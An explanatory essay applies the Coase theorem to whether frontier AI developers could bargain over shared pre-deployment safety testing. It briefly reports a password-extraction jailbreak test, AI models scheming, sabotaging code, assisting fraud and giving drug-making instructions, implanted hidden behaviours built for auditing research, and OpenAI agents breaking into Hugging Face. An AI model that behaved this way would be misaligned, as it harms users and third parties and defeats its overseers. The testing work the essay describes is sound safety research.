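# Could AI Developers Bargain Their Way to Shared Pre-Deployment Safety Testing? The Coase Theorem and Its Assumptions

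## What does the Coase theorem claim, and what does it take for granted?

The Coase theorem, named after the British economist Ronald Coase, who published the argument in 1960, concerns people whose activities conflict, such as a factory owner and the neighbours who breathe the factory's smoke. It holds that if the two sides can bargain at no cost, and the law is clear about who has which rights, they will agree on the arrangement that is worth most to them taken together. It also holds that they will agree on the same arrangement whichever side the law favoured at the start.

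The theorem is relevant to frontier AI developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest capability available. They compete with one another, yet a serious accident with one company's model could hurt them all. Pre-deployment testing, or checking a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour before its release or wide use, makes such an accident less likely. The company that pays for the tests gets only part of the benefit, and its rivals get the rest without paying. According to the theorem, the companies should be able to bargain their way to shared testing. They could pool their tests, test one another's models, pay jointly for an outside tester or exchange results. Whether they could reach such a bargain depends on the conditions under which the theorem is true, which are easiest to see in Coase's own example about cattle.

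### The rancher and the farmer

Coase (1960), in *The Problem of Social Cost*, imagined a rancher whose cattle stray onto a neighbouring farmer's unfenced land and trample the crops. Economists call this damage an externality, meaning a cost or benefit to others for which the party causing it neither pays nor is paid. Coase avoided the word because, according to Medema (2020) in *The Coase Theorem at Sixty*, a history of the idea and the disputes over it, he thought it implied a need for the state to step in.

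The standard advice at the time, which economists traced to Arthur Pigou of Cambridge, was to restrain whoever did the damage by making him pay compensation, taxing him or moving him elsewhere. Coase thought economists should instead ask which harm was larger. Letting the cattle roam harms the farmer, but protecting the farmer harms the rancher, because fewer cattle means less meat.

He gave figures for the damage, with the crop selling at $1 a ton:

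| Steers in the herd | Crop lost per year (tons) | Extra loss from the last steer (tons) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 6 | 3 |
| 4 | 10 | 4 |

Coase did not specify how much the meat was worth. We can assume the third steer would earn the rancher $2 a year after his other costs, the first two are worth far more than the crops they destroy, and a fourth would not be worth keeping under any law.

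Suppose first that the law makes the rancher liable for damage. The farmer then holds the entitlement, the legal right a party starts with. A third steer would earn the rancher $2 and cost him $3 in compensation, so he stops at two.

Under the opposite law, the rancher owes the farmer nothing. Without a deal, he would keep the third steer, which earns him $2 but costs her $3. She would therefore pay up to $3 to be rid of it, and he would accept anything over $2. Economists call such a payment, in money or some other benefit, a side payment. If they agree on $2.50, each is 50 cents better off, and the herd again stops at two. Coase counted the $3 the rancher could have received from the farmer as a cost of the third steer, just like the $3 he would have owed her under the other law. If the steer earned $4 instead of $2, he would keep it under either law.

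Each party's fallback is what it gets if they fail to agree. The bargaining surplus is the total gain from an agreement over those fallbacks. Here it is $1, the farmer's $3 loss minus the rancher's $2 profit.

The law still makes a large difference to the farmer's income. If the rancher is liable, she recovers the $3 of crops that two steers destroy. If he isn't, she bears that loss and also pays $2.50, which leaves her $5.50 a year worse off. The theorem is about how many cattle graze and how much grain grows, and doesn't cover who ends up richer.

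Sometimes the cheapest way to avoid the damage is for the victim to give up the activity being harmed. In another of Coase's examples, a farmer clears $2 a year from a piece of land on which a rancher's cattle do $3 of damage, and the rancher is liable for it. The rancher would pay anything under $3 to have the land left unplanted, and the farmer would accept anything over $2. If the law required compensation but left no room for a deal, the farmer would keep planting, and the two of them together would lose money.

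Coase applied the same reasoning to an English court case of 1879. A doctor had built a consulting room against the wall of a confectioner's kitchen, and the noise of the machinery kept him from listening to his patients' chests. The court ordered the confectioner to stop. Coase argued that if bargaining were free, the ruling would have decided only who had to pay whom. Whether the machines ran would have depended on whether they were worth more to the confectioner than quiet was to the doctor.

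### Two claims, and the cost of making a deal

Coase did not present any of this as a theorem. He came closest when he concluded that, if using the market costs nothing, the two sides end up with the most valuable combined output, and that this result is "independent of the legal position". George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, named the theorem in a 1966 textbook and stated it much more briefly, as the claim that under perfect competition private and social costs will be equal.

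Stigler had been among the first to resist the idea. Coase included an earlier version in an article on allocating radio frequencies that he submitted in 1959, and the journal's editor, Aaron Director, wanted the passage removed. Coase refused, and defended it one evening at Director's house before about twenty Chicago economists. By Stigler's account, the group began the evening twenty to one for Pigou and ended it unanimous for Coase. Medema notes that nobody took a vote, though Coase agreed that the story caught the flavour of the occasion.

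Medema separates two claims in the argument. The efficiency claim is that the parties will reach an efficient outcome, meaning that no change could make someone better off without making someone else worse off. If the parties can pay each other, this amounts to the outcome with the largest total gain. The invariance claim is that they will reach the same outcome no matter who holds the entitlement. Medema and Zerbe (1998), in *The Coase Theorem*, call a version with both claims "strong" and a version with efficiency alone "weak", and they show that economists have used the name "Coase theorem" for both versions. For AI developers, efficiency would mean that they share testing whenever doing so makes them better off as a group. Invariance would mean that they do the same amount of shared testing whether the law lets a company release an untested model or lets its rivals insist on tests.

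Both claims assume that bargaining costs nothing, which Coase called "a very unrealistic assumption". To make a deal, people have to find out whom to deal with, tell them that they want to deal and on what terms, negotiate, draw up a contract and check that everyone keeps to it. The costs of doing this are called transaction costs, and in Coase's judgement they are often high enough to prevent deals that would otherwise go through. In the example, the deal over the third steer has a surplus of $1. If lawyers and inspections cost $1.50, the farmer and the rancher will not make the deal. The size of the herd then depends on the law, and the rancher will keep two steers if he is liable and three if he is not.

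Coase cared about what happens when bargaining is costly. The bargaining result took up 14 of his article's 44 pages, and he used it mainly against Pigou's followers, who argued for taxes within a theory that already assumed away the costs of bargaining. In the real world, he wrote, markets, firms and governments are all costly ways of handling a harmful effect, so the choice among them, or the choice to do nothing, needs study case by case. In his Nobel lecture, *The Institutional Structure of Production*, Coase (1991) described the "infamous Coase Theorem" as a stepping stone towards analysing an economy with transaction costs. Citing him for the view that private deals will generally take care of externalities therefore misrepresents his argument.

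### Eight assumptions

Coase stated three assumptions: the rancher and the farmer sell in perfectly competitive markets, transactions cost nothing, and the law has assigned the rights before bargaining starts. His argument depends on more than these. In 1982 Elizabeth Hoffman and Matthew Spitzer, who needed to know what a laboratory test of the theorem had to reproduce, listed eight conditions that they found implicit in it. Medema and Zerbe reprint the list, which is paraphrased below.

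1. Two parties, and only two, bargain over each externality, so that nobody can sit back while others pay.
2. Each party knows the other's profits or preferences exactly: the farmer knows that the third steer is worth $2 to the rancher, and he knows that it costs her $3.
3. Markets are competitive, which means that neither party can move the price of meat or grain and the two cannot gain by squeezing their customers.
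4. There are no transaction costs of the kinds that Coase listed.
5. The courts cost nothing to use, so that either party can hold the other to the law, and to the contract, without losing part of the gain.
6. Firms maximise profit and consumers maximise expected utility, the average of how much they value each possible outcome, weighted by its probability; nobody turns down a good offer out of spite or a sense of fairness.
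7. There are no wealth effects: owning the entitlement, or having to pay for it, does not make anyone so much richer or poorer as to change what the disputed thing is worth to them.
8. When transactions cost nothing, the parties will strike any deal that benefits both.

*Environmental Applications of the Coase Theorem* (Deryugina, Moore and Tol, 2021) adds to this list that there must be no endowment effect, which is people's tendency to ask more for giving up a right than they would have paid to acquire it. If a farmer would pay $3 for undamaged crops but would want $5 to give up a right to them, the size of the herd he and the rancher agree on will depend on whether the law gives him that right.

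The conditions also matter for different parts of the theorem. Wealth effects and endowment effects mostly threaten invariance. The parties may still reach an efficient outcome, but which one they reach will depend on who started with the right. Coase later dismissed wealth effects as normally too small to matter, but Medema replies that a theorem can't rest on what is normally true. In Medema's own corrected version, rational parties with zero transaction costs reach an efficient outcome, but invariance holds only under further restrictions on what people want and can afford. Roughly, an extra dollar must matter equally to both parties, however rich either is.

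Economists also disagree about how far the second and fourth conditions overlap. Some count ignorance as a transaction cost because finding things out takes effort, so a world without transaction costs would be one in which everyone knows everything. Others treat the two conditions as separate. Medema concludes that the efficiency claim needs perfect information under either classification. Separating the conditions is useful for practical questions because two companies that can negotiate easily may still keep secrets from each other.

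### Why a good deal may fall through

Deryugina and colleagues set out a short textbook proof for two parties that shows where the eighth assumption is used. The assumption looks redundant because two parties who want only profit, know all the figures and can negotiate at no cost have no obvious reason to forgo available profit.

Write R(h) for the rancher's yearly profit with a herd of h steers, and F(h) for the farmer's. The efficient herd is the one that makes R(h) + F(h) as large as possible. Suppose that the farmer may forbid cattle altogether (a stronger right than Coase gave her, but the logic is the same). She offers to allow h steers in return for a payment T. The rancher accepts as long as R(h) − T is no less than R(0), his profit with no cattle. The most she can charge is therefore R(h) − R(0), and her own total comes to

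F(h) + R(h) − R(0).

R(0) is a fixed number, so she does best by choosing the herd that maximises F(h) + R(h), which is the efficient one. If instead the rancher holds the right, and would keep h* steers when left alone, she must pay him R(h*) − R(h) to reduce the herd to h. That leaves her with F(h) + R(h) − R(h*), which differs from her earlier payoff only by a constant, so she picks the same herd.

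The algebra plainly assumes that the farmer knows R and that the payment doesn't change what either side wants. The proof also assumes, less obviously, that the farmer names a price that takes the whole surplus and that the rancher accepts it, even though the deal leaves him no better off and he has no chance to ask for more.

Donald Regan, a law professor at the University of Michigan, objected in 1972 that nothing in the other assumptions guarantees this. In the case of the third steer, any payment between $2 and $3 leaves both parties better off than no deal, and neither full information nor the wish for profit singles one out. The rancher may demand $2.90 and threaten to keep the steer otherwise. The farmer knows that he would do better to accept $2.10 than to keep the steer. She also knows that refusing $2.10 would cost him only 10 cents, and that if he accepts it this year, he will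 face the same low offer next year. So she may refuse his demand, and he may carry out his threat, because no one would believe his threats if he never did. The steer then stays and they lose the $1 surplus, though neither misjudged the figures. For Regan the theorem was "a proposition in the theory of games", the mathematical study of situations in which each party's best move depends on what the other does, and it needed a proof in those terms.

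Medema reports that few economists took this up at first, because game theory had little place in economics before the 1980s. Coase wrote in 1960 that the size of the payment would depend on how shrewdly each side bargained, and that a rancher might even enlarge his herd to extract a bigger one. But he treated such manoeuvres as preliminaries to an agreement and assumed the parties would reach one. In 1982 the legal economist Robert Cooter went to the other extreme with what he called a "Hobbes theorem", according to which the parties never agree on how to divide the surplus.

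Medema answers that perfect information, taken strictly, leaves no room for threats. That works well against a party who exaggerates what the steer is worth, but less well against one who is stubborn, because one can know the other side's exact profits without knowing how long it will hold out. One can stretch "perfect information" to cover that too, or define a breakdown in talks as a transaction cost, but then the theorem is true by definition and predicts very little. Lü (2025), in *The Coase Theorem and Ideal Exchanges*, attempts a rigorous proof and runs into the same gap. Lü finds that some readings of the theorem are false and that one is true given a suitably idealised notion of exchange, but observes that without an exact account of how the bargaining proceeds, the parties can fail to reach an optimal outcome even when one exists. Whether people take the deals open to them can only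 be settled by observation, so Hoffman and Spitzer tested it in the laboratory.

For frontier developers, the most doubtful assumptions are that only two parties bargain, that each knows what a deal is worth to the other, and that a court can enforce the contract at no cost.

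## What could AI developers share in pre-deployment testing, and what do they share already?

AI developers would bargain over who writes tests, who runs them on whose models, who pays and who sees the results, much as the rancher and the farmer in Coase's example bargain over a third steer. The value of such a deal depends partly on how much testing costs and how much of that cost companies would save by sharing the work.

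### What testing involves and what it costs

Before releasing a model, developers want to know what it can do and what it tends to do. Capability tests measure whether the model could, for example, help someone break into a computer network or make a biological weapon. In behaviour tests, developers give the model a chance to misbehave, such as by deceiving a user or sabotaging a task, and record how it acts.

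A simple behaviour test from OpenAI shows the work that goes into testing. Testers put a password in a model's instructions, tell the model never to reveal it, and then send messages that try to trick it. One message asked for a poem whose initial letters would spell out the password. The score is the share of attempts in which the model keeps the secret. People have to think up the tricks, and sending them to the model takes computing power. A program often does the marking, but it sometimes makes mistakes, so people have to check it. OpenAI (2025) ran its tests on models from its rival Anthropic and found that, in one scenario, those models matched its own o3 model after it accounted for the marking program's errors.

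Other tests simulate long, high-stakes exchanges. VentureBeat, a technology news site, quoted Anthropic as writing that these involve so many design choices that "no single research team can explore the full space of productive evaluation ideas". Developers must also find out whether their tests work. According to the index of Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, the company trained models to commit open sabotage and reported in January 2026 that its pre-release audits could catch such a model. In March it released 56 models with implanted hidden behaviours, on which other researchers can test their own auditing methods.

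Developers sometimes also let outsiders test their models before release. In 2024 the AI safety institutes of the US and British governments jointly tested OpenAI's o1. According to NIST, the US standards agency that housed the American institute, the two institutes ran separate but complementary tests during a limited period of access. Engineers, scientists and subject specialists ran the tests, and OpenAI received the findings before it released the model.

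Some of these costs are fixed: a developer pays them once, however many models it tests. Others return with every model.

| Cost | Fixed or recurring | What pooling could save |
|---|---|---|
| Building test sets and the software to run them | Mostly fixed, but tests wear out | Most of it |
| Computing power | Recurs with each model | Little; companies can split the bill, but every model still has to go through the tests |
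| Expert staff | Fixed for designing tests, recurring for reading and judging results | The design work |
| Outside testers | Fixed for recruitment and secure facilities, recurring for each evaluation | The set-up |
| Delay to the release | Recurs with each model | Nothing directly, though waiting costs less if rivals wait too |

Tests become less useful as models improve. OpenAI wrote that it keeps making its evaluations harder and moves on from any that models pass perfectly. A test set therefore needs a new version every year or so, but developers can still share the cost of each version.

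A company that holds back a finished model to test it earns nothing from the model in the meantime, and may also lose customers to a rival that releases first. If all the rivals hold back for the same time, the second loss largely goes away, so an agreement can reduce the cost of testing even if testing takes just as long.

Demis Hassabis, who heads the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, proposed in July 2026 that the United States set up an organisation to test the most powerful models before release. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) quoted him as writing that the organisation's funding "would need to be substantial" and come mostly from industry, to attract first-rate technical staff and pay for large-scale computing. These are the main expenses, but the amounts are not given. Invented figures can still show how pooling changes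 the total.

Suppose that three developers each spend $10 million a year on building tests, and $2 million on running them for each of two new models. Each spends $14 million, and together they spend $42 million. If they build one set of tests and all use it, they spend $10 million on building and $12 million on running, or $22 million in all. The saving is $20 million. In general, if n developers would each have paid a fixed cost F, pooling saves them

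(n − 1) × F.

The running costs drop out of the formula because they are the same either way.

The real saving would be smaller, because a test written for one company's models may work poorly on another's. Some of OpenAI's tests replay conversations in which people got particular models to disobey their instructions. OpenAI ran these tests unchanged on Anthropic's models, but warned that the comparison was not strict because Anthropic's models might have other weaknesses that the conversations did not test for. If each of the three developers had to spend $3 million adapting the common tests, the saving would fall from $20 million to $11 million.

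Pooling everything also has a drawback, because three teams working separately will overlook different things. If all three companies rely on one set of tests, they will all miss whatever its writers overlooked. The developers would do better to keep their own tests and add a common set, which would save less money than relying on the common set alone but catch more faults.

### Four ways to share, and what each gives away

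The least intrusive form of sharing is for developers to use common tests. A developer that hands over its tests gives away the work that went into them and shows its rivals which dangers it worries about, but it doesn't give anyone access to its models. Anthropic already does some of this without asking for tests in return. In October 2025 it released Petri, a tool in which AI agents create test situations for other models, and in December it released Bloom, which generates tests for whatever trait the user wants to measure. Both are open source, so anyone may use and change them. In January 2026 Anthropic released a second version of Petri with 70 new scenarios.

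Some tests shouldn't be published. A test of what a model knows about biological weapons may contain dangerous information, and a developer that has seen the exact questions can train its model to pass. A company would want to give such tests only to partners who promise to keep them secret and out of their training data. An agreement could include those promises, which would let companies share tests they couldn't safely give away.

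Developers can also test each other's models. If a model is already on sale, a rival testing it learns little that a paying customer couldn't find out. Before release, the rival learns how capable the new model is, where it fails and roughly when it will appear. Testers looking for dangerous abilities often also want a version without the usual safeguards. In return, the developer gets an outside check on its own testing. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025), which analyses how US competition policy could accommodate such cooperation, argues that joint testing avoids blind spots peculiar to one company.

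A third option is for developers to jointly pay an outside tester. Each would show its unreleased model only to the tester, so its secrets would be safe if the tester is discreet. The companies would have to agree on whom to trust and how to split the bill. Felstead thinks industry bodies are useful for setting high-level principles and sharing some information, but expects direct dealings between developers to allow deeper collaboration, binding commitments and a hands-on exchange of expertise. The drawback is that rivals would see more of each other's work.

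Finally, developers can share what their tests found and what went wrong without sharing the models themselves. In one safety test in 2026, for example, a group of OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and code. Any company running similar tests would want to know how they did it. But a company that reports such an incident tells competitors about a weakness in its product or its precautions, while a company that only listens learns just as much without revealing its own. The company that only listens is free-riding, which means benefiting from an arrangement while others bear the burden, in this case more embarrassment than expense.

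Felstead lists other forms of collaboration, including shared computing power, which would help smaller companies test more intensively, and an agreement to pause development if a model crosses a danger threshold. Pausing would be a far greater commitment than sharing tests, because the developer would have to stop work on its main product.

### The exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic

In a bargain, each side gives something because the other does. Companies can also do the same thing at about the same time for their own reasons, which can look like a bargain from outside. The difference matters because the Coase theorem is about what people will do in return for something.

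In the clearest bargain so far, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their in-house safety tests on each other's models in the summer of 2025 and published the results that August. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and compared their scores with those of its own GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini.

All of these models were already public, so this was not pre-deployment testing. OpenAI reached Anthropic's models through the public API, which any outside programmer can use to send requests to a model. As a special arrangement, each company relaxed some of the safeguards outside its models that would otherwise have interfered with the tests.

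OpenAI's tests covered four areas:

- **Obeying the right instructions.** Anthropic's models did well when a user's demands conflicted with the instructions that the model had received beforehand, slightly better than o3. In the password test, both of them and o3 got perfect scores.
- **Resisting jailbreaks**, which are attempts to talk a model out of its safety training. Here Anthropic's models did less well than o3 and o4-mini.
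- **Making up facts.** Anthropic's models refused to answer as many as 70% of the questions. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini refused less often and made up more, in a test that did not let them look anything up.
- **Scheming**, or pursuing hidden aims by deception. The lowest rates came from o3 and Sonnet 4. Opus 4 did worse when it reasoned before answering than when it didn't.

Anthropic's tests of OpenAI's models covered sycophancy (flattering users or agreeing with them even when they are wrong), sabotage, self-preservation and help with misuse. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reported that no model from either company appeared seriously misaligned, and that o3 behaved most robustly. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini cooperated more readily with misuse, sometimes giving detailed instructions for making drugs.

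OpenAI cautioned against sweeping conclusions because each company knew its own models better than the other's, and because the tests put models in deliberately difficult situations, so the results are weak evidence of how often they misbehave in ordinary use. The benefits the two companies got from the exchange matter more for bargaining than the scores do. OpenAI said that most of the weaknesses Anthropic found matched its existing research priorities, so it learned less about new faults than about whether it was working on the right ones. It also valued Anthropic's tests in areas it might not have thought of, such as whistleblowing and "bizarre behavior". It found the tests easy to run on another company's models and thought that standard software would make the next round easier.

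The exchange was a barter in which each company lent its tests, lowered some safeguards and let its competitor publish an account of its models' faults. Agreement was easy because the two sides gave such similar things that they did not need to work out what the exchange was worth to each or settle on a side payment. The low stakes also made it easier to agree. OpenAI had launched GPT-5 in early August, so it already had a successor to the models Anthropic had criticised by the time the results came out.

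The two companies do not seem to have repeated the exercise. Anthropic's index of its alignment research runs to July 2026 and lists no second round, though that doesn't rule one out. Anthropic has continued to study its competitors' models. An October 2025 project tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI with more than 300,000 queries about conflicts between values. In July 2026 Anthropic published case studies in which models from several developers sabotaged code and assisted fraud. A company can test a competitor's model without an agreement once it is on sale, so a second exchange on the 2025 terms would add only the lowered safeguards and some goodwill. Access to unreleased models would add much more, but it would also reveal far more to a competitor.

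### The Frontier Model Forum

Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit industry body. Felstead's list of its members in 2025 also includes Amazon and Meta, but not xAI. The Forum's AI Safety Fund pays for independent research on reducing the risks of frontier models. This is a form of cost-sharing, but if the researchers publish their work, a developer that never paid anything can use it too, which complicates a bargain. Each member may have contributed because the others did, or because it thought the research or the good publicity was worth its own share, and the fund's existence is consistent with both explanations.

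In March 2025 the Forum announced what it called a first-of-its-kind agreement among its members to share information. The agreement appears to be a bargain in which members exchange what they know. Felstead notes that participation is voluntary and that very few details about how the sharing works are public. Outsiders can't tell how much the members have disclosed, or whether a member that discloses nothing still receives everything the others share. If it does, the agreement gives members little reason to share, although it permits them to.

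### Testing by the US government

Some developers let the US government test their models before release. On 5 May 2026, NIST announced new agreements between its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (*CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*). These agreements build on earlier partnerships with developers, which CAISI had renegotiated to fit the Trump administration's priorities.

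The agreements let CAISI evaluate models before public release and do further testing and research afterward. By May it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased. NIST did not give the cost. Developers often supply versions with reduced safeguards or none, so that testers can see what a model can do when safeguards don't restrict it. Testing can take place in classified settings, and specialists from other parts of the government may take part and give feedback. CAISI is concerned with national security, which includes dangers such as cyberattacks and weapons but not everything a developer might want to check.

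Each of these agreements is a bargain between one developer and the government. The developer gives early access to its model and gets expert testing, a chance to fix problems before release, and a good relationship with officials, which may matter as much. Google DeepMind promises nothing to Microsoft or xAI, and is not necessarily told what CAISI found in their models. Yet each of the three gains if CAISI helps another prevent an accident, and none has had to negotiate with a rival for that benefit.

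The developers would still have some outside testing if they reached no agreement among themselves, so a private deal is worth only what it adds to that testing. It could add a lot if CAISI has too few people or too little computing power for the work, or if the developers want tests unrelated to national security.

Government testing also shows that secrecy doesn't have to prevent outside testing before a release. Companies with no public arrangement for showing unreleased models to a competitor will show them to CAISI, a government office, even with the safeguards off. Presumably they do so because CAISI doesn't sell a rival product.

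### Parallel promises

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that frontier developers give independent evaluators the same kind of ongoing access as employees, with office space, badges and company laptops. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (ABC News, 2026) reported that Amodei said Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to this, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same.

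This was not a bargain, because Anthropic did not make its promise conditional on OpenAI's. If OpenAI had refused, Anthropic would still have been bound by its word. Anthropic's example may have put pressure on OpenAI, but pressure is not an exchange, and either company can stop without depriving the other of anything it had traded for. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, on 29 September. The accord is also closer to a parallel promise than to a trade among the signatories.

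### The talks of 2026

The most ambitious attempt at an agreement grew out of Hassabis's proposal. On 15 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body for the industry. Chris Lehane, its head of global policy, said the talks had been going on for several weeks, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026), which would place their start before Amodei's call for a slowdown on 12 September. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*, citing people familiar with the matter, also reported that the talks began before his call.

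On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies meant to start the body on their own, without government oversight, by the end of the year or early in 2027. Its working name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, or SAFA. Stan's (2026) *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* adds that it was modelled on FINRA, the organisation through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves.

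The companies had first wanted a body with federal oversight. According to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织*, a Chinese-language account of The Information's report, the White House drafted an executive order for a joint public and private regulator, but the effort stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia publicly objected. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards within the industry before the government took any further part.

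SAFA would combine several of these forms of sharing. It would support outside testing before release, set rules for how developers report safety incidents, certify independent auditors and specify how companies should carry out safety promises they have already made. The working group had not decided whether SAFA should run tests itself. According to 李, some members doubted that CAISI had the resources for increasingly complex tests and wanted to supplement its work, but nobody had settled how the two bodies would divide the work.

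If the companies complete the plan, it will be a full bargain. Each would spend money and time meeting standards because the others accepted them too, and would gain from the others' care as well as its own. But the companies had not yet settled the terms that would show how much each was giving up. Stan reports that nobody had set out SAFA's powers to enforce its standards, and the membership rules were also undecided. The planners did not expect to include Meta or many developers of open-source models in the first round of evaluations, though a developer could be included later if its model reached a certain level of capability.

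Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, had already accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepted that AI needs guardrails, but asked who would write them and whose interests they would protect. A participant in the Frontier Model Forum's work doubted that another organisation would solve much, because companies and policymakers sometimes create one mainly to respond to public concern. By early December 2026, the press had not reported SAFA's launch.

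## How would two developers strike the bargain if every assumption held?

Suppose there are only two developers, A and B, unlike in the talks over SAFA. They know each other's figures exactly, negotiate at no cost and can hold each other to a contract. We can then work out what they will agree on with simple arithmetic.

### One test under two legal rules

Developer A has finished a model and could test it before release. All figures here are invented and in millions of dollars. The test would cost A 12, including business lost during the delay, and save A 5 by catching faults that would be expensive later. It would also benefit developer B by 10, partly because a serious accident with A's model would hurt B too.

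A won't test on its own because it would spend 12 to save 5, a loss of 7. But the test is worth 15 to the two companies together, so running it produces a surplus of 3.

If the law lets A release the model untested, B has to pay for the test. A needs at least 7 and B will pay up to 10, so any price in between suits both. A price of 8.5 splits the surplus evenly, so each company gains 1.5.

If the law lets B insist on the test, A has to run it or pay B to be excused. A would pay at most 7 and B would want at least 10, so they make no deal and A runs the test, leaving A at −7 and B at +10. Compared with the first rule, A is 8.5 worse off and B is 8.5 better off, but A runs the same test.

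If B's benefit falls from 10 to 4, the test still costs 12 but is worth only 9 to the two companies together. If A has the right to release untested, B offers at most 4, A wants at least 7, and the test does not happen. If B has the right to insist on the test, A will pay up to 7 to be excused and B will accept anything over 4. They might agree on 5.5, and again the test does not happen.

| B's benefit from the test | A's or B's right | Deal | Does the test run? | A's result | B's result |
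|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A may release untested | B pays A 8.5 | Yes | +1.5 | +1.5 |
| 10 | B may insist on the test | None | Yes | −7 | +10 |
| 4 | A may release untested | None | No | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | B may insist on the test | A pays B 5.5 | No | −5.5 | +5.5 |

In general, let the test cost A an amount c, save A an amount s and benefit B by b. When A may release untested, B can buy the test if b is greater than c − s. When B may insist, A can buy its way out if c − s is greater than b. Both rules therefore lead to a test exactly when

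s + b > c.

The companies would decide how much to test in the same way. Suppose a second round of tests would cost A another 6, save it another 1 and benefit B by another 3. The second round would cost 6 but be worth only 4 to the two companies combined, so they would stop after the first.

According to the theorem, the two developers would therefore reach the outcome that is best for them, which may be no test at all. Harm to the public would affect the bargain only to the extent that one of them would pay to avoid it.

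### Sales that move to the rival

A and B also compete for customers. Suppose A's cost of 12 includes 4 in sales lost while its model's release is delayed, and B gains all of those sales. Then B's benefit of 10 includes those 4, and only 6 comes from the lower risk of an accident.

The sales don't change the surplus, because B gains what A loses. Without them, the test costs 8, saves A 5 and benefits B by 6, so the surplus is still 3. But the sales give A a reason to wonder why B wants the test.

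Suppose a test takes just as long and costs just as much but finds nothing. It would cost A 12 and bring B 4 in sales. If A has the right to release without testing, the test doesn't run, because B would pay at most 4 for it and A would want at least 12. If B has the right to insist on the test, it still doesn't run, because A would pay up to 12 to avoid it. But B then collects at least 4 for dropping a demand that had nothing to do with safety. The outcome is efficient, but it gives B a reason to invent more demands.

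With full information, A at least knows which kind of test B is asking for. Without it, A could not tell whether B was worried about safety or wanted a head start.

### Who holds the right today?

American law in December 2026 leaves a developer in roughly A's position under the first rule, at least in relation to its rivals. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, is the model for most of the state legislation. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) explains that SB 53 leaves companies to design their own ways of managing risk, requires them to disclose the evidence behind these, and gives government bodies the power to check their claims. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that a company could announce that it does essentially nothing about a risk and still comply. It could also drop a commitment by publishing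 a new policy.

The penalties are small compared with the cost of a serious test. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the law caps them at $1 million per violation. If A promised a test in its published policy and then skipped it, it would still be 6 better off after paying a fine of 1. An earlier Californian bill would have required yearly outside audits and set fines for a first violation at up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model. For a model trained with $200 million of computing power, the fine could have reached 20, which would have led A to run the test.

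New York and Illinois have followed California in passing AI laws. American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three states' laws as concerned with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. New York's RAISE Act began as a more demanding bill, but Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* (2026) notes that the governor's amendments brought it closer to SB 53. The state laws may not last in their present form, since the federal government has opposed state regulation of frontier AI, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

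Developers have voluntarily agreed to federal testing and signed the White House accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the White House also has a framework for evaluating models, which it reviewed with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others but declined to publish. A developer that has not seen the framework can't be sure what officials expect of it or of its rivals.

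The European Union's AI Act goes further by requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them. But under the accompanying Code of Practice, developers may choose internal assessments over external ones, as CCIA, a technology lobby group, pointed out when it argued against compulsory audits in New York. Developers in Europe would therefore bargain over what to add to the compulsory evaluation, such as an external assessment.

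These laws create duties to governments, so a rival cannot waive them. In the case where B's benefit is only 4, A could pay B to drop its demand, but A would still have to run the test, leaving the two companies 3 worse off between them. A government might want that result anyway for the public's sake.

A third possible rule, which Coase applied to his rancher, would make developers pay for the damage their models do. If A had to cover all of B's losses from an accident, the test would save A the 6 it would otherwise owe B as well as its own 5. That total of 11 is less than the test's cost of 12, so A would need 1 more to run it. B would pay up to 4, the value of the sales it would gain if testing slowed A down, because A's liability doesn't cover those sales.

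In practice, B probably couldn't recover the whole 6. Much of its loss would come indirectly, through frightened customers or hurried regulation, and courts seldom award damages for such losses. Europe's revised product liability rules, which apply from 9 December 2026, treat software as a product, but they compensate only individuals, not companies.

American law is unsettled even where the damage is direct. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a public interest law group sued OpenAI, arguing that it "is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). The group wants a court order to stop the agents from hacking again, and OpenAI says the suit is without merit (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). Such an order would be closer to a right to insist than to a claim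 for damages.

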